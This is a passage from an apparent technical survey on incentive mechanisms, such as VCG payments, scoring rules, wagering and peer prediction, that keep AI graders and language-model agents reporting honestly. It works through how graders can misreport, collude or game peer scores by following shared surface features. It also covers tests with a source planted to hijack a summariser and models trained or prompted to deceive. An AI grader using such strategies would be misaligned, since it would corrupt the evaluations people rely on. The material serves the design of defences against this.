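3. Charge the grader the difference between that total and the others' total for the selected response.

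In the running example, x wins with 21 points against 19 for y.

| Grader | Others' total for x | Others' total for y | Payment | Value of x | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 14 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 16 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without A, the others would have chosen y and been 2 points better off, so A pays 2. B and C pay nothing because x would have won without either of them. If B reports 0 for x, y wins by 19 to 14. B then pays 3, because the other graders value x at 14 and y at 11, but B values y only 1 point more than x. Its value minus payment falls from 7 to 5.

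The general proof is short. Let v(o) be a grader's true value for outcome o, and let S(o) be the total that the others report for o. If the rule selects w, the grader ends up with

v(w) − (max S − S(w)) = v(w) + S(w) − max S

The grader can't affect max S, the highest total the others report for any outcome, so it does best when the rule selects the outcome with the largest v + S. The rule selects that outcome if the grader reports v honestly. Honesty is therefore best whatever the others report.

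An honest grader also never does worse by taking part than by staying out and accepting the others' choice. For example, grader A pays 2 to get a response worth 9 instead of one worth 5.

The proof depends on charging each grader for the loss it causes the others. Suppose A instead had to pay its own score for x. If it reported honestly, it would pay 9 points for a response worth 9 to it. If it reported 7.5, x would still win, by 19.5 to 19, and A would come out 1.5 points ahead. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which studies advertising in language model responses, also charges bidders their own bids, but its argument for honest bidding relies on a different model of what bidders want.

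### Roberts' theorem

A designer may not want to maximise the plain total. The economist Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 how little else payments can support. His theorem assumes that there are at least three outcomes, that the rule can select each of them and doesn't use chance, and that each grader's values could be any numbers at all. If some system of payments makes honesty best whatever the others report, the rule must select the outcome o with the highest

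k₁v₁(o) + k₂v₂(o) + … + kₙvₙ(o) + c(o)

Here each k is a fixed weight for a grader, never negative and not all zero, and c(o) is a fixed bonus for outcome o. Such a rule is an *affine maximiser*. The designer can give a trusted grader more weight or a safe default response a larger bonus, but must set these numbers before seeing the reports. Giving all the weight to one grader makes that grader a dictator, so the theorem allows dictatorships along with many better rules.

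Payments can't make graders honest under a rule that selects the response whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the other graders' lowest scores are 5 for x and 7 for y. If A reports 10 for x and 6 for y, the rule selects y. If A reports 5 for x and 2 for y, it selects x. With the others' reports fixed, each response must have a single price for A, since otherwise A would submit whichever report gets that response at the lowest price. If A's true scores are 10 and 6, A will report them honestly only if x costs at least 4 more than y. If they are 5 and 2, A will do so only if x costs at most 3 more than y. No prices meet both conditions.

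This example uses scores between 0 and 10, so it doesn't need Roberts' assumption that values are unrestricted. When values are restricted, other rules may work. The designer can test any rule as in this example, by checking whether a consistent set of prices exists.

### Fine-tuning one model on several reward models

Sun and colleagues apply these payments to their setting, where several groups fine-tune one shared language model. The penalty for moving away from the original model depends on the model chosen but not on the submitted reward models, so it acts as the bonus term c(o). The training rule is therefore an affine maximiser.

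Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating its score for the response it likes least. Sun and colleagues study rewards scaled so that each group's highest score is 1 and none is below 0. They prove that understating then does better than honest reporting whatever the other groups do, as long as the group's lowest score is above 0 and its scores are not all equal.

A group whose lowest score is already 0 can usually still exaggerate its other scores. Under the most common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a group gains by slightly raising its score for a response it likes better than the trained model's average output, or slightly lowering its score for one it likes less. A group that scores every response 0 or 1 has no room to exaggerate.

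To see what the payment does, suppose a model produces x and y equally often before training. Group 1 values x at 1 and y at 0.5, and group 2 values them the other way round. The penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1.

| Group 1's score for y | Probability of x after training | Group 1's value | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, honest | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
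| 0 | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The misreport raises group 1's value by 0.061 but its payment by 0.091.

Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is best in general under this payment, that no payment is negative and that no honest group ends up with a net loss. The result also holds when groups can overstate their size to get more weight. For common penalties, including the KL divergence, any other payment that keeps groups honest differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

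The guarantee weakens if the provider works with inaccurate copies of the reward models. If each score is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With an error of 0.02, a group of five can gain at most 0.2 points, compared with the maximum of 5 points it can get from any model. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives a similar bound for advertisers when a platform can only estimate what an advertisement is worth to them.

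Computing the payments is a bigger practical problem, because the provider has to know what model it would have trained without each group. With three groups, that takes four training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can look for the best alternative among the checkpoints saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra compute, but those checkpoints depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the alternatives independent of the group's report but can make a payment negative.

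Their experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on two tasks. In one, a group that cared about harmlessness shared an assistant with a group that cared about humour. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To misreport, a group either overstated its size or subtracted some of the other group's rewards from its own. Both misreports raised the group's value but raised its payment by more, so honesty was best in every case.

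These results are calculations of what each report would have earned, and no group or model chose its reports strategically. To save computing power, the researchers selected the best of a finite set of blended models instead of searching all possible models. The guarantee then holds only if the set doesn't depend on what the groups report. If a provider builds the blends from the submitted reward models, a false submission can change the set.

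### Charging for influence without training

The VCG proof assumes that the rule finds the best outcome. If the rule can miss it, a grader may gain from a misreport that leads the rule to a better outcome. Training a language model never guarantees finding the best outcome, so Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, propose MOSAIC, a mechanism that needs no training. They designed it for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's reply, but the participants could equally be graders with a stake in the reply.

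MOSAIC generates several candidate replies, and each participant scores all of them. It then draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to

exp(total score / τ) × (reference probability / generation probability)

The reference probability is how likely an ordinary, user-focused model is to write the reply. The generation probability is how likely the model that wrote the candidates was to write it. Their ratio corrects for candidates that the generating model produces too often. A larger τ keeps the result closer to the reference model. As the number of candidates grows, the draw approaches the output of a model trained to maximise total score with a KL penalty.

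Honest reporting is best for each grader with any set of candidates, however small. The reply is drawn from a distribution that is exactly the best one over those candidates, once we count the penalty, though it may be far from the best distribution over all possible replies. The payments can therefore work like VCG payments for a choice among lotteries over the candidates.

Suppose the candidates are x, y and z from the running example, τ is 1 and the correction ratio is 1 for each. With honest reports, MOSAIC selects x with probability 88% and y with probability 12%. B's expected value is 7.12 and its payment is 0.04. If B reports 0 for x, the probability of y rises above 99%, but B's payment rises to 2.99, so its expected value minus payment drops from 7.08 to 5.00.

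One weakness is that participants may influence which candidates are generated. A reference model rarely mentions a particular brand, so Soumalias and colleagues add a short description of each advertiser to the generating model's prompt. Their theorem covers the scores but not the descriptions, which they say should be factual and easy to verify. A grader that could write its own instructions for the generating model would have influence it doesn't pay for.

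A participant that dislikes every candidate can also end up with a negative payoff. But if the set of candidates is fixed, taking part never leaves it worse off than staying out, because the others' choice would have affected it anyway.

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 user queries with 25 random seeds each, using Llama-2 7B and two advertisers per query. With advertiser descriptions in the prompt, 20 candidates came close to the estimated optimum. Four candidates with descriptions did better than 20 without them, and without descriptions the mechanism did not raise the advertisers' rewards. Reaching the optimum took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. The advertisers were prompted copies of the same model and always reported honestly, so the experiment measured revenue and the quality of the choice, and the evidence for honesty comes from the theorem.

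### What a payment is to a trained grader

A fixed model that scores responses has no stake in how many points it holds. A payment can affect a grader's reports only if it influences the grader's training, matters to the grader's goals as an agent, or matters to its supplier.

If a developer trains B with a reward based on how much B's own users like the selected response, the developer can subtract B's VCG payment from that reward. As the proof showed, B's reward is then v + S minus a number that B can't affect, so this in effect trains B on its own value plus the others' reported values. Reports that help B less than they hurt the others now lower its reward.

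The payment must have the right weight. If the developer subtracts only a fraction k of the payment, B does best by reporting its true scores divided by k, as far as the scale allows, so with k = 1/2 it doubles them. In the running example, B gains by giving x a 0 if k is below 1/3, because it then loses less than 1 point to the payment and gets an outcome worth 1 point more to it.

A developer with this much control can usually take the simpler option of rewarding B for predicting its users' ratings accurately, whichever response wins. This removes B's stake in the decision. Payments are more useful when the stake has to remain, for example because the grader also acts on its users' behalf. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Soumalias and colleagues trained graders on such a reward, so we don't yet know whether training would lead graders to report honestly in practice.

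Each grader could start with a budget of points and spend them on changing decisions. Points have value only because a grader can use them later, and their value changes over time. On the last prompt, leftover points are worthless, so B would spend 3 to gain 1. A grader with one point left doesn't have the 2 points that A needs to make x win, however strongly it prefers x. In both cases, "value minus payment" no longer describes the grader's preferences, so the proof doesn't apply. Regular refills and a long series of similar decisions would reduce the problem but not remove it.

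Charging the supplier money fits the theory best, since companies do trade off outcomes against money. But the rule then maximises what the outcome is worth to suppliers, which may have little to do with quality. A supplier that earns a great deal when y wins can honestly report a high value for y and pay for the result, even if y is the less accurate response. The panel needs someone to report the users' losses, or a reference model that limits how far suppliers can shift the result. If the scores are supposed to be beliefs about accuracy, the developer should pay for accurate information instead.

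### Do changing prompts defeat payments?

A language model may value the same outcomes differently under different prompts. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that VCG payments therefore fail for such agents. Guo claims to prove that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honesty no longer the best strategy for at least one agent.

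In the proof, an agent prefers outcome a to outcome b by an amount D under its actual prompt, and honest reports lead to a. Under another prompt, it would prefer b. If the agent reports the values it would have had under that prompt, the rule selects b. Guo then finds cases where this misreport leaves the agent better off.

But the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so agents receive money for harming others. Let α be the other agents' total value for a minus their total value for b. With the correct sign, the misreport lowers the agent's value by D and raises its payment by α, so its utility changes by −D − α. The rule selected a when everyone was honest, so D + α can't be negative, and the agent can't gain. With the sign reversed, the change is −D + α, which is positive whenever α is larger than D. B in the running example would then *receive* 3 points for giving x a 0, although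 its prompt never changed. The proof therefore shows a fault in the reversed payment and doesn't establish anything about prompts.

The correct theorem also covers the misreport that Guo has in mind. It implies that a grader can't do better than reporting honestly, even by giving the report that the same model would give under another prompt.

Prompt-dependence still makes it hard to decide which of a grader's values should count. Suppose B scores x, y and z at 7, 8 and 2 as a safety reviewer but at 9, 4 and 2 as a general assistant. Under either prompt, VCG gives B no reason to misreport its current values. But VCG doesn't determine which set of values is the right one, or protect the panel from a person who changes B's prompt.

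The best answer is to treat whoever chooses the prompt and bears the payment as the participant. If a supplier does both, its interests don't change with the wording of the prompt, and it does best by choosing a prompt that makes B report the supplier's true values. If the developer writes the prompt, it should fix the wording before the panel sees any responses. This answer is weaker for an autonomous agent with no supplier behind it, because the agent's values might change between the report and the outcome. An honest report could then work against the agent later.

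Guo proposes replacing VCG with *obviously strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. A sequence of take-it-or-leave-it offers can have this property. Such mechanisms help an agent that can't follow the VCG proof, but they don't determine which prompt expresses its real values either.

### Joint misreports

Under VCG payments, each grader acting alone does best by reporting honestly, but two graders can easily get around this by misreporting together. Suppose B and C both report 0 for x and are honest about everything else. The total for x falls to 9, and y wins with 19.

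| Grader | Others' total for x | Others' total for y | Payment | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Either misreport alone would have led to a charge of 3 points. Together they lead to no charge, because each makes it look as if y would have won without the other. A's value falls from 9 to 5, though A is no longer charged 2 points.

A supplier can do the same thing alone by entering B twice. If both copies report 0 for x, y wins and neither copy pays. The mechanism is also vulnerable when both copies report honestly, because it counts B's values twice.

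The developer can prevent this by treating all graders with a common owner or shared weights as one participant. If B and C had the same supplier, the rule would charge that supplier for the combined effect of their reports. With only A's report, the rule would have chosen x, which is worth 4 points more to A than y, so the supplier would pay 4 points for a joint gain of 2. This works only if the developer knows who controls each grader, and it doesn't stop separate suppliers from colluding secretly.

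### Where the payments go

In the running example, A pays 2 points and nobody receives them. Giving them to the other graders would bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose B and C share A's payment equally. If B raises its score for y from 8 to 9.9, x still wins, by 21 to 20.9, but A's payment rises from 2 points to 3.9 and B's share rises from 1 point to 1.95.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that when graders' values are unrestricted, no payment system can always select the outcome with the highest total value, make honesty each grader's best strategy whatever the others report, and have payments that always add up to zero.

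How much an imbalance matters depends on how graders are charged. If the charge is a term in a training reward, nothing is transferred, so an imbalance is harmless. If graders are charged points from a budget of influence, the number of points in circulation gradually falls, and the developer has to replace the lost points with allowances that don't depend on anyone's reports.

If the developer keeps the payments, it profits from disagreement and could add a fake grader to raise them. For example, a fake grader that gives y 1.9 points and everything else 0 would raise A's payment from 2 to 3.9. The revenue is also unreliable. If every group wants the same model, all the VCG payments can be zero, and the provider gets nothing towards the cost of training. The provider can add a fixed fee without giving anyone a reason to misreport, but a group that gains little from the shared model may then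 not take part.

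## Scoring graders against each other when the truth is unknown

A developer who wants to know whether a response is correct needs graders to report what they believe, and can reward them for accuracy. These rewards can keep a grader honest if it cares only about its own score and not about which response wins.

### When the truth comes out later

If the developer later learns the truth, it can use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, 1 − (r − o)², where r is the grader's report and o is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. As in the earlier example, a grader that shades its honest report by d lowers its expected score by d², so an honest report has the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule, which scores a grader by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, is also proper.

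Some rewards that look reasonable aren't proper. If the reward is 1 − |r − o|, a grader that believes 0.6 expects 0.52 from an honest report and 0.6 from reporting 1. Banded rewards have the same problem. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a platform that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater that believes 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report and 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more.

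### Weighting graders by their record

If the same graders judge many items, the developer can give more weight to the graders with better records. The standard method, called multiplicative weights or Hedge, multiplies each grader's weight by e^(−η × loss) after every item. The loss is (r − o)², and η sets how fast the weights change.

The loss comes from a proper scoring rule, but the exponential removes the incentive to report honestly. The curve e^(−η × loss) flattens as the loss grows, so a grader prefers a gamble between a small loss and a large one to a middling loss with the same average, and it can create that gamble by exaggerating its belief. With η = 1, a grader that believes 0.8 expects its weight to be multiplied by 0.874 if it reports honestly and by 0.881 if it reports 0.9. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) had already given examples of experts who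 gain influence in this way.

Hao and Duan replace the exponential weight update with a linear one. They study human raters who judge statements about traffic or radio channels, and sensors later show whether those statements were true. After each round, the platform multiplies a rater's weight by 1 − α × loss. The expected multiplier is highest when the expected loss is lowest, so raters do best by reporting what they believe. This also holds over many rounds if the answer to one question doesn't change how well the rater expects to do on later ones.

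The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the reports. Hao and Duan prove that, over T rounds with N raters, its total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five raters, this bound is 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. The first bound is weak, since always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. In a simulation with five raters, the best one held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. This was an easy case because the best rater's reports were at most 0.1 from the truth, while every other rater's were at least 0.45 away.

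The median rule also keeps raters honest in this setting, but its excess error per round may not shrink, because it never gives more weight to raters who prove reliable. Another common method estimates the truth from the reports and rewards raters whose reports are close to that estimate, so a strategic rater can gain by siding with the majority.

AI graders would need reference labels in place of the sensors. If a label is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports, a grader's best report differs from its belief by at most ε.

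A bigger weakness is that Hao and Duan assume raters try to maximise their weight, but a rater's influence depends on its *share* of the total. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, α is 1/2, A's true estimate of the probability that the response is right is 0.6, and B will report 0.9. To maximise its expected share after this round, A should report about 0.58. If the response is wrong, B loses much of its weight, so a given improvement in A's accuracy raises A's share more than it would if the response were right.

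An earlier update avoids this by working with shares directly. It multiplies each grader's share by

1 − η × (own loss − average loss weighted by share)

The shares still add up to 1, and a grader's next share falls linearly with its own loss. Honesty therefore maximises its expected share in the next round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) points out that the platform doesn't have to rescale the weights, a step that could bring back the incentive to misreport. The update comes from *wagering mechanisms*, in which forecasters stake points on their forecasts and the better forecasters win points from the worse ones. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of updates to shares, only those equivalent to a wagering mechanism keep reports honest.

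### Wagers that depend on the question

A grader's record doesn't show whether it knows the answer to the next question. In WALLA, a scheme from Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the wagers serve as weights in the combined forecast. Once the truth is known, a model that wagered w receives

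w × (own score − baseline − c × w)

The baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a constant. For any positive wager, the model's forecast affects only its own proper score, so honest forecasting is best whatever the others do. If its expected advantage over the baseline, by its own estimate, is a positive amount A, its best wager is A/(2c). If the expected advantage is negative, its best wager is zero. With c = 0.5 and an expected advantage of 0.1, the best wager is 0.1. Older wagering mechanisms lack the c × w term, so a forecaster with any expected advantage should wager as much as it can, and its wager reveals little about the size of that advantage.

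The choice of baseline matters if a model can see the others' forecasts. Suppose two models with equal wagers forecast 0.2 and 0.8. Their average Brier score is 0.66 whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.75. If the baseline is the others' average score, a model with no information of its own can therefore make a guaranteed profit by forecasting 0.5 with a small wager. Using the score of their average forecast as the baseline prevents this.

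Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They froze each model and trained a small network to choose the model's wagers from its internal state and past payouts. In one test, only one of several copies of a medical model received the abstract needed to answer each question. With four copies, equal weighting was right on 71.7% of questions and WALLA on 87.0%. With eight, equal weighting fell to 67.2%, while WALLA was right on 87.1%.

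In a forecasting test, stated confidence was a poor substitute for a wager. The evidence often made the informed model less certain, so weighting by confidence gave more weight to the uninformed copies and did worse than equal weights. WALLA did much better than either method. When four different models answered general-knowledge questions without extra material, WALLA scored 86.8%, about the same as the best model alone at 87.2%.

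These experiments show that models can learn useful wagers. The frozen models could not misreport their forecasts, so only the theorem supports the claim that models will report honestly, and it assumes that a model's only objective is its payout.

### Using another grader's report in place of the truth

If the developer never learns the truth, they can use peer prediction. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed scoring each report by how well it predicts another participant's report.

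Suppose half of all items are good, and A and B each judge an item correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If A judges an item good, B will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If A judges it bad, B will call it good with probability 0.32. The developer converts A's verdict into the matching probability that B will call the item good, 0.68 or 0.32, and gives A the Brier score of that forecast. If B is honest, A's expected score is 0.78 for an honest verdict and 0.65 for the opposite one. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither grader gains by changing its behaviour alone.

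It is also an equilibrium for both graders to always say "good". Each then scores 0.90, more than for honest work, and neither gains by changing alone. Such an *uninformative equilibrium* also saves the graders the effort of reading the items. The developer must also know the probabilities 0.68 and 0.32, which is difficult without a record of the graders' accuracy.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), and later Shnayder and colleagues (2016), addressed both problems by scoring graders over many items. In the simplest version, the score is how often A and B agree on the same item minus how often A's verdict on one item matches B's verdict on a different item. The second rate measures how much agreement to expect from their general habits.

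| What A and B do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A is honest, B always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A is honest, B reverses every verdict | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every verdict | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both report a surface feature | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

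A grader that always says "good" now earns nothing, and the developer doesn't need to know how accurate the graders are. Two graders that both reverse their verdicts still score the same as two honest ones, but a few items with known answers are enough to tell the two pairs apart.

### When graders share a surface feature

In the last row, both graders ignore quality and report something they can identify without error, such as whether the response contains a bulleted list. If half the responses contain one, the graders' reports always match on the same response and match half the time on different responses. Their reward is 0.50, nearly three times the reward for honest reporting.

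If both graders report some shared feature of the response instead of its quality, their reports are no longer independent given the true quality. Under that independence assumption, agreement beyond the graders' general habits can come only from quality. But the score is twice the covariance between the two graders' reports, whatever causes it. When both graders see the feature perfectly, reporting it scores higher than reporting honestly if between 10% and 90% of responses have it.

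If B is honest and the feature is unrelated to quality, A has no reason to switch to reporting the feature, because doing so scores 0. But suppose B already follows the feature on a random share of items, perhaps because of a bias left over from training. Once that share passes about 26%, A scores higher by following the feature than by judging quality. Training both graders on the peer score could then strengthen a bias they already share.

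Scoring graders against each other can also rank honest graders wrongly if some of them make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, which Kohli measured between AI judges. Their pairwise score is 0.31, compared with 0.18 if their errors were independent. A third grader, C, is 90% accurate and makes independent errors, so it scores 0.24 with either of them. A and B therefore average 0.27 each and C averages 0.24, so the most accurate grader gets the lowest score.

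The developer has several possible repairs, each with a drawback. If it can name the feature, it can group responses that match on that feature and make comparisons across items only within each group. Two graders that follow the feature then agree just as often across items as on the same item, so they earn 0. Honest graders still earn 0.18 if half the responses in each group are good, but only 0.12 in a group where 80% are good. The developer could also rewrite all responses in one format before grading, or choose graders with different training data and sources of evidence. None of these steps helps much against a feature that nobody has noticed.

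Checking some items against the truth also discourages graders from following features the developer hasn't noticed. On checked items, the developer scores A against the true label instead of B's report, so A earns 0.30 for honesty and 0 for following a feature unrelated to quality. But if B follows the feature, then on unchecked items A still earns 0.50 for following it and nothing for honesty. If the developer checks 5% of items and the graders can't tell which, each checked item needs about 32 times the weight of an unchecked one before A prefers honesty. Scoring only the checked items would remove the reward for following the feature, but would leave far fewer items to score.

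### Truthful Text Summarization

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply the multi-task score to web pages that an AI search system summarises. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The sources play the part of graders, and their reward is a place in the summary. The efficient version works as follows:

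1. Split the sources at random into two groups and draft a summary of each group.
2. Break each draft into short claims that are either true or false.
3. For every source, have a language model decide whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim from the *other* group's draft.
4. Score the source by its agreement with other sources on the same claim, minus its agreement with them across different claims.
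5. Drop every source that scores below a cutoff, and write the final summary from the rest.

Drawing the claims from the other group means that a source can't choose the claims used to score it.

A source's expected score is proportional to how much more likely it is to support a true claim than a false one. Lying and guessing both reduce that difference. Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, honest research does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than ignoring the evidence. The proof assumes that the other sources are informative on average, that a place in the summary is worth more to a source than the effort of research, and that sources' errors are independent given the truth.

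Jiang and colleagues also give a bound for a limited number of claims. Suppose sources are 80% accurate and address every claim, and half the claims are true. The bound then requires about 2,000 claims to guarantee that reversing half its stances gains a source no more than 5% of the value of being included. An ordinary search summary contains far fewer claims, though fewer may be enough in practice. Many claims would not be needed if the chance of inclusion rose linearly with the score, but they prefer a cutoff because scores in their tests fell into clearly separate clusters.

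The tests of TTS used 1,100 queries from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news and drugs. Each query had seven sources written by a language model. Four were faithful paraphrases of the reference answer, one was correct but very brief, one was plausible but false, and one contained instructions meant to hijack the summariser.

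| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keep only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement rewarded these sources and ranked the hijacking source above truthful ones. TTS scored the four sources close to zero and kept the right order. A truthful source's score fell steadily as it reversed more of its stances. TTS cost about $0.07 per query.

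The gains are large, but the test favors the method. The four reliable sources agree because they all paraphrase one text, which happens to be correct. Four paraphrases of a false article would agree just as closely, and TTS could not distinguish them from the reliable sources. The experiments include a group that contradicts everything, which the score is designed to catch, but no group that shares a specific mistake.

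### Peer prediction with language models

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out most of what a grader writes. A developer can apply peer prediction to free text by using a language model to estimate the probabilities. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM, a metric that estimates how much information a model's judgement shares with a reference judgement, which need not be correct. A benchmark built on GEM ranks models by how well they review academic papers.

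Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a similar idea for both evaluation and training. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model scores

log P(answer, after reading) − log P(answer, before reading)

If two graders are each 80% accurate and the expert knows how their verdicts relate, honest graders score 0.07 on average, using natural logarithms. They score 0 if they always say "good" and 0.69 if they both report the shared surface feature. Another repair is to let the expert see the responses. If it has learned that graders follow the feature, it can then predict B's verdict without reading A's, so A gains nothing by reporting the feature.

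Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. A second theorem shows that this holds approximately for large, varied groups with different beliefs. Both theorems assume that a model's only information is its private answer, so they don't cover cases where the models also share a second signal.

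The training test started with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers. An expert model with only 135 million parameters then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. Training the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The pairs stayed fixed, so training could not repeatedly search for features that raise the score.

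In tests, the scores separated honest models from deceptive ones better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than chance on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often work out the answer alone, so another model's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert depends on that answer, so a misleading one harms its prediction more.

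The same dependence on the expert can make the scores misleading. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

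Whether honest models score higher also depends on how many participants deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four models, honest models outscored a single deceiver but scored lower than the deceivers once half the group deceived. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four deceived, and results were mixed with three.

### Stakes that outweigh the score

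All these schemes assume that a grader wants only a high score. If it also cares about the decision, it will misreport whenever changing the decision is worth more to it than the points it loses.

Three graders, each 80% accurate with independent errors, decide by majority vote whether a response passes. One of them, A, judges the response bad but wants it to pass. Under the multi-task score, an honest verdict earns A 0.18 points on average and the opposite verdict earns −0.18, so lying lowers A's expected score by 0.36. A's vote decides the result when the other two split, which happens 32% of the time. Lying therefore benefits A if a pass is worth more than about 1.1 points to A. If the graders are only 60% accurate, lying lowers A's expected score by 0.04 and A's vote decides the result 48% of the time, so lying benefits A even if a pass is worth only 0.09 points. The deterrent is weakest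 on difficult items, where the developer is also least able to check the answer.

The developer can multiply all the scores by a constant, but it has to know roughly how large the stake is. With probability forecasts, even a large multiplier leaves some distortion, both with a confidence cutoff, as in the earlier example, and without one. Suppose the decision uses the average of n forecasts, a rise of 1 in that average is worth b to a grader, and the developer multiplies the Brier score by k. The grader's best report is then its true belief plus b/(2nk), as far as the scale allows.

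In TTS, a mostly honest source can include some false claims and still score above the cutoff. A source with 80% accuracy, full coverage and balanced claims has an expected score of 0.18, and the cutoff in the experiments was 0.06. It could reverse a third of its stances before its expected score fell to the cutoff. A false claim that no other source makes is even safer for the source, because TTS doesn't use that claim to score it. For example, a page paid for by an amusement park could report the weather accurately and add a false claim about the park. WALLA has a similar weakness. A model with a stake in the outcome can gain influence by placing a small wager w on a question where it has no advantage, because the penalty, c × w², is tiny when w is small.

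If graders share a stake, peer scoring can reward them for acting on it. Suppose A and B come from one supplier, which also produced half of the responses. If both call that supplier's responses good and all others bad, the supplier's identity serves as the surface feature from the table, and each grader earns 0.50 instead of 0.18. Treating A and B as one participant and never scoring them against each other removes this reward. They still have a stake in the result, though, and addressing that requires a strategy-proof rule or a charge for influence.

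## Testing whether AI graders report honestly under a chosen rule

A grader can't benefit from lying under a strategy-proof rule, but it may not realise this and may lie anyway, either because it misreads the rule or because it hopes for an advantage that doesn't exist. It may also report honestly under a manipulable rule only because it hasn't yet found a lie that would benefit it. A developer therefore can't use a proof about the rule to predict how a particular model will report.

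### Matching markets with language models

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language models in matching markets, where a procedure assigns applicants to places. Five applicants each ranked five places, and each place had one opening. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out good strategy-proof procedures here, because each applicant's preferences depend only on the place it gets.

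Every applicant was a language model, either GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the prompt, the researchers gave each model its true ranking, everyone else's preferences and the steps of the procedure, but didn't name the procedure or say whether honest reporting was the best strategy. They combined five sets of preferences with three stories (jobs, high schools and nursery places) and ran each combination 100 times.

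| Procedure | How it works | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Each place provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant until nobody is rejected | Yes | Mostly close to 100% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities at different places | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 |
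| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) | Deferred acceptance, rerun without applications that blocked others for nothing | No | 87% where a lie could pay |
| Boston | Every acceptance is final at once | No | Clearly the lowest |

On the two sets of preferences where lying could lead to a better outcome under EADA, the models misreported 13% of the time under EADA and 5% under deferred acceptance. In a comparable experiment with people, the figures were about 30% and 45%, respectively. So the models were more honest than people under both procedures. Unlike people, they were also more honest under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, than under EADA.

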